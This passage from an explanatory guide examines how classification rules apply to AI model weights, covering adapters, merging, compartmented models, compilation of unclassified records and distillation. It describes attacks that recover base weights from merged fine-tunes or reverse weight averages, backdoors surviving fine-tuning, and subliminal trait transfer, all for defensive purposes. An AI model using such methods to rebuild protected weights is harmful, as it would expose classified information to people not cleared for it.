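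Email addresses often follow a pattern, so the adapter might only have made the models better at guessing them. To check this, Li and colleagues put the same adapters on two otherwise similar models, only one of which had been trained on the addresses. Recovery rose from 42 to 63 per cent in that model and did not rise in the other. The Wikipedia training had hidden some of the information in the model trained on the addresses without removing it.

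The attack worked much less well on random pairings and on models that had gone through unlearning. A randomly chosen code name may therefore be harder to recover than the name of an official in a known post. But this was only one attack, and the unlearning methods agencies might use also have weaknesses.

Backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give an answer chosen by an attacker, provide related evidence. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in a base model usually survived LoRA fine-tuning and often still worked nearly 100 per cent of the time. The models tested were small text classifiers, and a trigger is not the same as a memorized report, but ordinary fine-tuning can't be relied on to clean a model.

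In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) argues that a fine-tune inherits its base's knowledge and memorized data because fine-tuning mostly changes style and format. Câmara did not test this experimentally and runs a company that develops competing models. The argument also does not support the claim that the laboratory's Secret fine-tuning taught the public model very little, since experiments in *TRAP* show that fine-tuning can store rare details.

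The model trained on the manuals is therefore Secret until 30 November 2051, like the model it came from. The public manuals don't change its level.

### Recovering a base from its fine-tunes

A team might try to make a safer version of the Secret model by training an adapter that makes it avoid the reports, then merging the adapter into the weights. Merging carries out the addition in the formula and saves the result as one ordinary model, so the file no longer shows which part of each weight came from the base.

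Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that an attacker with several merged versions of the same base can undo this. Their method works on each table of weights in turn:

1. Average the versions to get a first estimate of the base.
2. Subtract the estimate from each version. Keep only the strongest patterns in what remains, because a LoRA adapter can only make a limited number of independent changes.
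3. Subtract those patterns from each version, average the results to get a better estimate, and repeat.

The attack needs no training data and never runs the model. It recovered the original weights almost exactly from five versions of an image generator, and from 8 or 12 versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Recovering the language model's weights took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The method does not cover full fine-tuning, which can change every weight independently.

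Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024. *LoREnc* (2026) describes one that encrypts certain components of the base model and adapter, so that neither works properly without a key. The key restored the original results, while fine-tuning on up to 100,000 images failed to restore an encrypted image generator. These tests measure whether the model works, not whether the unencrypted weights contain memorized text, so *LoREnc* would not be a reason to remove a classification marking.

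If the laboratory gives partners several "safe" merged versions of its Secret model, it should assume that anyone who collects them can rebuild the original. Each version should be classified Secret anyway, but approving them one at a time could miss this combined risk.

An adapter for the Secret base model is harder to classify when it was trained on public manuals. It contains none of the base's weights and cannot run without them. But training calculates every update to the adapter by passing text through the base, so the adapter depends on the Secret weights as well as the manuals. Its dimensions also reveal part of the base's design. No published work seems to measure how much of a base's training text could be recovered from such a file. The engineer should protect the adapter as Secret and ask an original classification authority for a decision.

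### Merging and averaging

If the laboratory merges its Secret adapter into the public model, the result is Secret, because anyone who has the merged model can subtract the public weights and recover the adapter's changes, apart from small rounding errors. If engineers merge files with different classification levels, the merged model takes the highest level and the longest duration, as a document with several sources would. The laboratory also loses the advantage of keeping the classified material in a small separate file.

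Some developers average the weights of several models with the same base to combine their skills. Averaging weakens what each model learned but doesn't remove it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a public model scored 8.1 on mathematics tests, a version trained on mathematical text scored 50.4, and an average of several specialised models scored 17.5.

An attacker may also be able to reverse the average. Suppose the laboratory averages its Secret model with three unclassified ones. In one position, the Secret model's weight is 0.34 and the other three are each 0.30, so the average is 0.31. An attacker who has the three unclassified models can calculate:

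```
4 × 0.31 − (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30) = 0.34
```

Repeating this for every weight recovers the Secret model, apart from rounding errors. Averaging a classified model with unclassified ones should therefore never lower its marking.

These rulings are inferences from the general rules and use the same presumption as the laboratory's other files.

| File | Ruling | "Derived From" line |
|---|---|---|
| Public base after adapter training | Unclassified in itself if its hash still matches; handle at the system's level | None |
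| Adapter trained on the reports | Secret | Multiple Sources, listing all 20,000 reports |
| Public model merged with that adapter | Secret | The adapter file |
| Differences between the step 2,000 model and the public one | Secret | The step 2,000 file |
| Step 2,000 model trained further on public manuals | Secret | The step 2,000 file |
| Average of the step 2,000 model and unclassified models | Secret | The step 2,000 file |
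| Adapter trained on public manuals for the step 2,000 model | Protect as Secret and refer | Wait for the authority's decision |

### One model for users with different clearances

A correct marking on the file doesn't settle who may use the model. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. If the whole Department shared one model, Mehta said, it could give people information they weren't cleared to see. He was less worried about secrets reaching the public, because the models would be separate military versions.

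The same problem can arise among people who all have Secret clearances but work in different compartments. Suppose 12,000 of the laboratory's reports belong to one compartment and 8,000 to another. When an analyst from the first compartment uses a model trained on all of them, its output may include facts from the second.

Disconnecting a system from the internet keeps outsiders away but does not separate the users inside from one another. In *Building a Specialized GPT*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, Army programme manager Brandon Stackpole describes training a general model first on unclassified military text and then on classified data inside an isolated system. In this design, the model must also find and cite documents instead of answering from memory, but permission checks on those documents don't cover facts already in the weights.

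Limiting a shared model to people allowed to see all its training data would be safe but could exclude most of the intended users. Agencies could instead train a separate model for every combination of permissions, but ten compartments would require 1,023 models.

In *SecureLLM*, Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2024) at MIT and the US Space Force propose training one adapter for each compartment. When a user logs in, the system connects only the adapters that the user has permission to use, so no conversation involves weights trained on forbidden data. To combine adapters, the system runs the base model separately with each one and takes the highest score that any of them gives to each possible next token. The researchers also point out that agencies sometimes put false information in one compartment to protect the truth in another. Separate adapters keep the two versions apart, whereas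 a single model would learn both.

SecureLLM tested its design on three invented databases by asking a 7-billion-parameter model to turn questions into database queries. It scored each query by how many corrections it needed for its size, with zero being perfect. The design averaged 0.21, better than the 0.35 of a single model trained on all three databases. When another AI model had reworded the questions, the design scored 0.30 and the single model 0.28. Keeping the adapters apart therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all in these tests, but the comparison was not very demanding, because the single model got at most 3.3 per cent of the questions that spanned databases completely right. The results don't show that the design would work as well for intelligence analysis.

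FlexOlmo uses larger removable parts. Each data owner trains an "expert", a set of extra layers, alongside a frozen copy of the same public model. A router selects which experts process each token. Removing an expert is meant to remove everything the model learned from that owner's data. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

Shi and colleagues also tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents from each model by prompting it with the first 32 tokens of each document and generating ten continuations. They recovered 1.6 per cent of the documents from a model trained only on the mathematical data, 0.7 per cent from the combined model and 0.1 per cent from a public model that had not been trained on the data. If the documents had been Secret reports, they would have recovered 70 from the combined model. The combined model's lower rate does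 not justify a lower marking, because a thief could remove the other experts and attack the mathematics expert more directly.

When staff delete an expert, they should also delete the part of the router that selects it, because that part starts as an average of numerical summaries of the data owner's documents and then trains on the same data. An optional last stage tunes all parts of the router together, using public text chosen because it resembles the private data. After that stage, deleting one expert may leave traces of its data in the rest of the router. Skipping the stage lowered the average score by only about one point, so an agency with classified data should skip it.

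FlexOlmo's experts each trained on 50 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as the laboratory's reports contain, so adapters would suit the laboratory better. With either design, each part takes the classification of its own training data, and a system that connects several parts takes the highest level among them. The separation also depends on how well the documents are sorted. If a report in the first compartment quotes one from the second, training will put the quotation into the wrong adapter. When a user cleared for both compartments connects both adapters, the model may answer questions that it couldn't answer with either adapter alone, so its answers may be more sensitive than anything in either compartment.

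## When unclassified material adds up to a classified model

The laboratory's Secret files all get their markings from Secret reports. A model trained only on unclassified documents has no classified source, so a derivative classifier has no marking to carry forward. An original classification authority may still be able to classify the model if the documents together reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

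### The compilation rule

Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526 lets an authority classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and no single item may reveal it on its own.

Suppose an unclassified shipping list shows that a base receives a particular coolant every month, and a published paper explains that only one type of radar uses it. Together they reveal that the base has that type of radar. If an authority can explain how disclosing that fact would damage national security, it can classify the combination and leave both documents unclassified.

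The Department of Defense's 2025 manual describes such a compilation as a whole greater than the sum of its parts. It tells authorities not to classify a collection merely because it brings a large amount of information together, unless they can describe the damage. The size of a model's training set is therefore not a reason to classify the model. Compilation can also raise the classification level, so that several Confidential items together become Secret.

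In the Department, only an original classification authority can decide that a compilation is classified. The authority should check whether another authority has already classified it, then put the decision in the programme's classification guide. The manual provides questions to help authorities find risky combinations, such as whether information in a programme has revealing associations with public information, other programmes, or particular people, commands or companies. The question about public information is especially difficult to answer for a fine-tuned model, because its base model was trained on a large part of the public record.

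If the guide doesn't cover a compilation, a derivative classifier can't decide whether it is classified. An engineer who thinks a model reveals a new relationship must protect the file and refer it, as with any other file that no guide covers.

A vague guide entry causes nearly the same problem. Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, describes guides for communications security that classified any "substantially complete" inventory of certain equipment. Whoever decided whether that meant 75 or 99 per cent of the items was making an original classification decision. Quist also cites a puzzle about a force of 500 missile silos, where the location of one silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say what level applied to a list of 23 or 499 locations.

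### The argument against classifying compilations

Quist, a classification specialist at Oak Ridge, thinks authorities should rarely need to classify a compilation of unclassified items. If the compiler has added nothing of substance, the compilation should be unclassified too, because an adversary who can obtain the items can put them together. In 1956 a Defense Department committee made a similar complaint, listing the classification of compiled unclassified data among the Department's attempts "to do the impossible".

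Quist relies on a principle from the Energy Department's guides that nobody should be able to divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If a collection of unclassified items reveals a secret, someone was wrong to treat them all as unclassified. The remedy is to classify enough of them that an adversary can't work out the secret from the rest. The Atomic Energy Commission gave this advice in 1959 about shipping and production records, which were harmless individually but could reveal important totals.

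Quist also argues that if releasing each item causes no damage, the total damage from releasing them all must be zero. This is the weakest part of the case, because documents that are harmless separately can do damage when someone reads them together, as in the radar example. Quist partly allows for this by treating associations between items separately from compilations and accepting that an association can be classified. The current order makes no such distinction and permits authorities to classify compilations because of the associations they reveal, whereas the 1982 order in force when Quist wrote referred only to information "in the context of other information".

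Classifying a collection achieves little if an adversary can assemble it independently, but unclassified material is not necessarily public. An adversary can download published papers but may be unable to get thousands of unclassified records from an internal network. Even an adversary who gets some of them may not know how many are missing. The completeness of a compilation may itself be classified, according to Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance quoted by Quist.

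Quist also concludes that the effort of producing a compilation, however great, is not enough on its own to justify classifying it. By the same reasoning, the cost of training a model on public text would not alone justify classifying the model.

### What the courts have accepted

The idea behind the compilation rule is often called the mosaic theory. Courts have mostly considered it in cases under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records and sue if an agency withholds them.

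Becker (1987), in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, wrote a particularly detailed federal appeals court opinion on the theory. A Quaker organisation had asked for bulletins that listed the Department's classified and limited-distribution research reports every two weeks, with summaries of some. No individual entry was classified. The Department argued that someone with all the bulletins could work out the direction of American weapons research. It said even the disappearance of a topic would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, because it would suggest that the research had either ended or become too secret to list.

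The court accepted the theory. Becker compared the bulletins to a jigsaw puzzle, whose picture people can guess before every piece is in place. He left the Department to judge how many entries would reveal too much. The organisation argued that the Department should at least release every entry that was not classified. The court rejected this because the theory applies only to material that is unclassified to begin with.

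However, the two sides' experts disagreed about what the bulletins contained. The Department's expert found summaries in 9,083 of the 12,334 entries in a computer file for 1983, or about 74 per cent. The organisation's expert had read four issues and found very few. The court sent the case back to settle this disagreement, over the objection of one judge who thought the titles alone were enough. According to Quist, the trial court later refused to release the material and did not issue a written opinion.

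In a 1978 case, the National Security Council refused to release a list of its policy studies, including those with unclassified titles, because the dates and sequence would show how the White House responded to world events. The court agreed, but did not rule out a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order.

In *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, a case about military readiness, a reporter asked for resource ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified, but the Army argued that the full set would reveal its overall capability. The Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1982) reports that the appeals court sided with the Army and gave its sworn statements "the utmost deference". The court also rejected the argument that different people could request the ratings one at a time, because the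 Army said it would notice. After first refusing the request, the Army changed its rules to make a single unit's ratings Confidential, which is the kind of remedy Quist recommends.

Agencies have lost some of these cases. In 1976 a court ordered the Defense Department to release all the unclassified entries in an index of report titles, and the Department then released the whole index.

The courts defer because agencies know things that judges don't, including what adversaries already have and what they are looking for. Congress also expected judges to give agencies' statements substantial weight. Agencies began using the mosaic theory more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and David Pozen criticised how this deference works in practice in a 2005 note in the Yale Law Journal. Pozen considers the theory essentially valid but objects that agencies apply it in ways nobody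 can disprove, according to the abstract discussed in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*. An agency can always suggest that some unknown adversary has the missing pieces, and a requester can't show that no such adversary exists. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* reports Pozen's view that this makes the theory especially prone to abuse. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

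A 1982 privacy case shows how far the reasoning can go. According to the Department of Justice, a court let the Navy withhold the total quantities of drugs it supplied to Congress's medical office. The records named no patients, but the court thought that someone who already knew part of a member's medical condition might learn the rest from them.

Pozen's criticism should matter to an official classifying a model, even if a court would defer to the decision. Deference shows only that judges would be reluctant to overrule the agency, and the official still has to identify a relationship and the damage its disclosure would cause. The official can also test part of the claim by prompting the model about the relationship and checking its answers against the documents.

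### Whether models can connect facts across documents

Experiments show that models can sometimes learn a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and well-known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

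Combining two facts seems to be harder. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested versions of GPT-3 on questions that joined two facts, such as the dialling code of the country where a celebrity was born. The models had probably learned each fact in training but rarely seen the two together. Even when they could answer both parts separately, they got the combined question wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

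*The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used invented facts, so the models could not have seen the combined answers before. When the two facts needed for an answer were in different training documents, models including GPT-4o did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. They could combine the facts when they wrote out their reasoning first.

This last result should not reassure an agency much, because someone who steals the weights can let the model reason at length, or ask for each fact separately and combine them by hand. The three papers also date from 2022 to 2024 and tested models much less capable than current ones, so the successes they report are better evidence about current models than the failures.

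### Applying the rule to a model

The case for classifying a model under the compilation rule is that training and prompting can connect pieces of unclassified information. A foreign analyst with 50,000 documents has to find the few that matter and notice how they relate, but with a model trained on them, the analyst may only have to ask a question. If the answer reveals a damaging relationship that no single document reveals, the weights seem to meet the test in section 1.7(e). The rule concerns what the compiled information reveals, so it shouldn't matter that nobody can find the documents in the model file.

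The case for classification is much harder to make for a model that is merely good at finding connections. The order requires an authority to identify or describe the damage from disclosure, and the possibility that the model might connect something important does not meet that requirement. If all its training documents are public, another government could train a similar model, so classifying this one would protect very little.

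A capability also may not count as information. The order defines information as knowledge that can be communicated, or documentary material in any physical form, that the government owns, produces or controls. A weights file is documentary material. The ability to answer new questions is closer to a skill, and an agency can't classify an analyst's skill at writing reports, even though it can classify the reports.

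But facts about a capability are information. One of the order's categories covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to national security. An authority could use it to classify the fact that a government model can find a certain kind of hidden military site, or the test results that prove it. If someone could learn how the capability works by studying or running the weights, the authority could classify the weights too. This would be an ordinary original classification decision about the model, and the authority would not need to show that unclassified items had formed a compilation.

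The compilation rule therefore applies to a model that reveals a particular relationship an authority can name, but not to a model's general ability to connect facts. This is an inference from the order's wording, because no public decision has applied the rule to model weights.

A later version of the model may fall outside the decision if it no longer reveals the relationship, just as a version may if it has lost a classified capability. The guide should therefore include a test for whether a version still reveals the relationship.

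### A fleet's maintenance records

Suppose the laboratory wants to help mechanics diagnose faults in a fleet of 200 transport aircraft. It fine-tunes a public model on 50,000 unclassified maintenance records, 250 for each aircraft. Each record describes a fault and its repair, and gives the aircraft's number and the dates it left and returned to service. The records are on an internal network and have never been public.

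One record might show that an aircraft waited nine days for a pump. The complete set shows how many aircraft were fit to fly on any given date. A tester asks the model what share of the fleet was ready on 1 March, and it outputs 63 per cent. The figure from the records is 61 per cent (122 of 200 aircraft).

One close answer could be luck, so the engineer tests 24 dates. Suppose the fleet's average readiness was 61 per cent, and always guessing 61 would be wrong by an average of 6 percentage points. The fine-tuned model is wrong by an average of 3 points and the unmodified public model by 15. The fine-tuned model has apparently learned something about how readiness changed over time. The coin-flip experiment suggests how this could happen, since each record is a small piece of evidence about an overall rate.

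The engineer should also check whether any single record states the fleet's readiness outright. If one does, the compilation rule doesn't apply to that figure, because an individual item already reveals it. An authority would need to decide whether that record should have been classified.

If no record or guide covers fleet readiness, the engineer protects the model and refers it to the authority with the test results. The authority can identify the relationship between many individual repairs and the readiness of the fleet. It can also describe the damage, which is that an adversary could time an attack for when few aircraft can fly. The Defense Department's manual lists maintenance cycles, spare parts, failure rates and readiness dates among the information that may need classification, and *Taylor* is a close precedent for treating combined readiness data as sensitive.

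The authority still has to decide how many records are too many, and statistics can help. Suppose an adversary obtains the complete records of *n* aircraft, chosen at random from a fleet of *N*, and uses the share of them that were ready to estimate the readiness of the whole fleet. If *p* is the true share, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

```
margin = 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]
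```

For this fleet, *N* is 200 and *p* is 0.61.

| Aircraft covered | Maintenance records | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | ±20 |
| 50 | 12,500 | ±12 |
| 100 | 25,000 | ±7 |
| 150 | 37,500 | ±4 |
| 200 | 50,000 | 0 |

The estimate improves gradually, so there is no natural point where the records become a classified compilation. If the authority decides that serious damage begins when an adversary can estimate readiness to within about 10 points, it could set the threshold at 60 aircraft. An engineer could apply that number without making an original classification decision. But the calculation describes what someone could learn from the records, and a model trained on them may be less accurate.

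If 50,000 records reveal something Secret inside a model, they also reveal it in the maintenance database, where anyone with access could use a spreadsheet to count the aircraft more accurately. It would make little sense for the authority to classify the model and leave the complete database on an unclassified network. Moving the database to a Secret network would protect it but might keep out the mechanics who need it.

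Following Quist, the authority could instead classify the item that makes the combined information revealing, such as the dates when aircraft return to service. If the authority concludes that the damage would not be serious enough to justify classification, it could also keep the database unclassified but restrict access to it. That conclusion would apply to the model too.

For the model, the laboratory could more simply remove aircraft numbers and dates from the records, shuffle the records and train a new model from the public base. This is similar to scrambling the titles in the National Security Council case. Mechanics need to know which repairs fix which faults, and they can probably get that from a model trained without aircraft numbers or dates. The laboratory should then repeat the readiness test, because the text of a repair note may still mention a date or an aircraft.

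If the authority decides that fleet readiness is Secret, its guide could include these entries:

| Element of information | Level |
|---|---|
| One maintenance record that does not state fleet readiness | Unclassified |
| The fleet's readiness rate on a particular date | Secret |
| Dated records that identify aircraft, covering 60 or more aircraft in one collection | Secret |
| Weights trained on such a collection, including every checkpoint after the first record | Secret |
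| Weights trained only on records without dates or aircraft numbers, if the authority's readiness test finds no fleet information | Unclassified |

The entry for checkpoints avoids a dispute about partly trained models. If the training program shuffles the records, a checkpoint saved after 5 per cent of them will have been trained on about 12 records from each of the 200 aircraft, but on the full history of almost none. A threshold based on complete histories would therefore be difficult to apply.

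The authority should also choose a declassification date that suits the information. Last month's readiness figures could help an adversary plan an attack, while figures from five years ago may be of little use. The manual encourages authorities to consider whether operational information will need less protection after a certain date or event. If the old figures could reveal a lasting weakness, such as a part that fails every winter, the authority can list that weakness separately and protect it for longer.

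## Student models trained on a classified model's outputs

The fleet's maintenance model learned from unclassified records that mechanics wrote. The laboratory's 8-billion-parameter student may also learn only from unclassified text, but its teacher, a Secret model, wrote all of that text. The cleared staff making the student have permission to use the teacher, unlike outsiders who might try to copy it through queries.

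### How the student learns

Distillation inside the laboratory has four steps:

1. Engineers write or collect a large set of prompts.
2. The teacher answers each prompt. A program saves the text and sometimes also the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next words.
3. The student reads each prompt and answer, and predicts every word of the answer from the words before it.
4. The program measures how far the predictions were from the teacher's and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer.

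If the program saved only the text, the student learns to give a high probability to each word that the teacher wrote, as in ordinary fine-tuning. If it also saved the probabilities, the student learns to match them. The usual measure of error at one position, called the loss, is:

```
loss = sum over all words of  t × ln(t ÷ s)
```

Here *t* is the teacher's probability for a word and *s* is the student's. Suppose an answer begins "The convoy will head" and only three words could come next:

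| Next word | Teacher | Student | t × ln(t ÷ s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.2355 |
| south | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.0811 |
| east | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.0693 |

The loss is 0.0851. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13, the loss falls to about 0.007, and it reaches zero when the two models' probabilities match. The student would learn from the text alone only that the teacher produced "north". The probabilities also show that the teacher assigned "south" twice the probability of "east".

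Many programs first flatten the probabilities using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's figures become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the less likely words count for more. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues used this setting in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) and found that higher temperatures reduced how much the student memorized.

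In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it, so there are no teacher-written answers to review.

### The student's other parent

Most student models start from an existing model's weights, so they derive from both that model and the one whose outputs they are trained on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made small versions of its R1 reasoning model by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, including one with 8 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples prepared with R1.

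Much of the starting model remains after distillation. Tsatsos trained a simple program to recognise harmful requests from the internal activations of four starting models, then applied it unchanged to their distilled versions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score changed by at most about 0.01.

An engineer therefore has to check the starting weights as well as the answers. If a team prunes the Secret model and then restores its quality by distillation, the student starts from Secret weights, and reviewing the answers can't change that. The hypothetical laboratory avoids this problem by starting from a public 8-billion-parameter model.

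### Skills and memorized passages

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages. They used the same passages to train two smaller models of equal size, a baseline trained directly on the text and a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for it. On new text, the student closed about 17 per cent of the gap in prediction error between the baseline and the teacher. In two other model families, students closed more than 80 per cent of the gap.

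The student reproduced little of the text that the teacher had memorized. The teacher reproduced 0.33 per cent of the passages exactly, the baseline 0.17 per cent and the student 0.07 per cent. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not, the student reproduced only 18. Another student, trained on text generated by the teacher, reproduced 50.

Most of what the first student memorized was predictable text that the baseline had memorized too. In an intelligence archive, such text would probably be standard headings and warnings, not code names. But the results don't transfer directly to the laboratory. Both students trained on at least the first 50 tokens of each real passage, which would make copying more likely than in the laboratory's case. The web passages also contained no duplicates, whereas intelligence reports repeat many facts, and the tests looked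 only for exact wording.

Results from translation models are less reassuring. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) had teacher models retranslate their own training sentences, then trained student models on the new translations. The teachers reproduced only 18.4 per cent of the original translations word for word, yet the students reproduced 3.4 per cent more of the originals than baseline models trained on them directly. On a stricter measure, which counts translations a model produces in full after seeing at most three-quarters of the source sentence, the increase was 57 per cent.

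In both studies, students memorized less than their teachers but still learned some text from them. The tasks and measures differ too much to give a rate that an agency could apply to its own archive.

### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. A student trained on the remaining numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

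Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary sentences. They had teacher models paraphrase 1,000 sentences faithfully and used an AI judge to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A second judge rejected only about 2 per cent of those that passed. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, but it shows that a student can acquire a trait even when a reviewer checks every sentence correctly.

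Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a teacher to love owls shifts its activations in one direction, and training on its output shifts the student's activations the same way. That direction doesn't represent owls in a model with different weights.

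The teacher and student do not always need to share a base for a preference to transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on number sequences and compared them with controls. When the teacher and student had the same base, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain was 35.3 points. When the two models started from different random weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19 per cent of students exceeded every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points, though a few students gained up to 61.1 points.

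Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter, but Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a small model. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced it strongly in a Qwen model, more weakly in Gemma and hardly at all in Ministral. An agency can't assume its own models are free of the effect without testing them.

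A classification authority might be concerned if a student model acquired a skill from its teacher, though not if it acquired a preference for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 general instructions, and removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. Training a student on these answers with the most effective type of adapter raised its counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In a control experiment, answers from an untrained teacher had no such effect. A student from a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, almost the same as its control.

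The team also trained a teacher model on an arbitrary mathematical function, which the student could not have learned from public text. The student learned part of the function, but only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. Its predictions then explained 38 per cent of the variation in the results, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. From text alone, the student learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function.

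That function is the closest thing to a secret in these experiments. None of the experiments shows a student learning a particular name, date or sentence from a teacher's training documents through answers unrelated to those documents. The risk is greatest when the student has the same base model as the teacher and trains on the teacher's probabilities, and the laboratory can avoid both conditions.

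### Distillation as a way to clean a model

Distillation can also fail to transfer some of a model's knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used unlearning to suppress its Korean. A little more training on Korean text restored the ability. But when they distilled the unlearned model into a student with random starting weights, the student learned Korean much more slowly. In some tests it was nearly as slow as a model that had never trained on Korean.

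In another experiment, the team trained two students to match a teacher model that had never learned Korean, starting one from the old bilingual weights and the other from random weights. Both students gave almost the same answers as the teacher. But the one with the old weights relearned Korean much faster, because its weights had kept knowledge that no longer appeared in its answers.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues instead added random noise to the unlearned model's weights and used distillation to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one retrained without the unwanted data, and producing it took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. On a 2-billion-parameter public model, the method made knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons harder to restore, but it lowered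 the score on a general knowledge test by about 5 per cent.

The laboratory's public starting model has never trained on the reports either, so it should have a similar advantage without the extra training needed to start from random weights. However, Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to their teacher models before using them to train students. The laboratory's teacher is meant to retain the contents of the reports, and its answers will draw on them unless someone filters those answers. The experiments also measured broad abilities such as Korean and multiplication, so they don't show that distillation removes every individual fact.

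### A student trained on classified answers

Suppose the laboratory has its Secret model summarise information about a foreign port, then trains the student on the summaries. If the summaries restate information from the reports, they are Secret, and the student has trained directly on classified text. The usual presumption then applies, and the student takes the highest classification level and longest duration of any summary in the set.

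The ruling is the same if nobody has reviewed the answers, which is consistent with the intelligence agencies' 2025 rule for marking a system's output.

Probabilities need the same treatment even when the text is harmless. An answer might say that a ship left "a northern port", while the saved probabilities show that the port's name was almost as likely to appear. A file of 500,000 answers, with 300 tokens per answer and 32 saved probabilities per token, contains 4.8 billion numbers, too many for anyone to realistically check by reading. Software can remove words from the probabilities, as Dubiński and colleagues did, but only words that someone has listed. The laboratory should therefore presume that both the file and any student trained on it are Secret.

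### Reviewing half a million answers

The harder case is a student trained only on the text of 500,000 answers, each of which a reviewer has judged unclassified. At 30 seconds an answer, the review would take about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person, so the laboratory would probably want software to do much of it.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a public example of such software, a tool for detecting worrying conversations about nuclear weapons that Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration announced in August 2025. The tool is a classifier in the computing sense, a program that sorts text into categories, and its labels do not make information classified.

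According to Anthropic, the agency's staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that distinguish weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine and policy, at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company. Anthropic's staff turned the list into the classifier. To test the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' conversations, they generated artificial prompts, ran it on them and asked the agency to check the results. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts.

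The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. Only about 80 of the roughly 300 prompts would then have been harmless, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 3 or 4 per cent. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a further step that summarised flagged conversations together identified these as harmless.

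The agency's experts decided what they could share before the company built anything. In the laboratory's distillation, the secrets go into the teacher first, and reviewers then try to keep them out of the teacher's answers. If the laboratory needs only a narrow tool, it could follow the nuclear example and have experts write unclassified training material.

If it does use the teacher's answers, it should estimate how many classified ones its reviewers will miss:

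```
expected misses = classified answers the teacher wrote × share that reviewers miss
```

The nuclear-risk classifier missed 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts. It did a different job, so this rate is only an illustration.

| Classified answers before review | Missed at 5.2% | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 26 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 520 | 100 | 10 |

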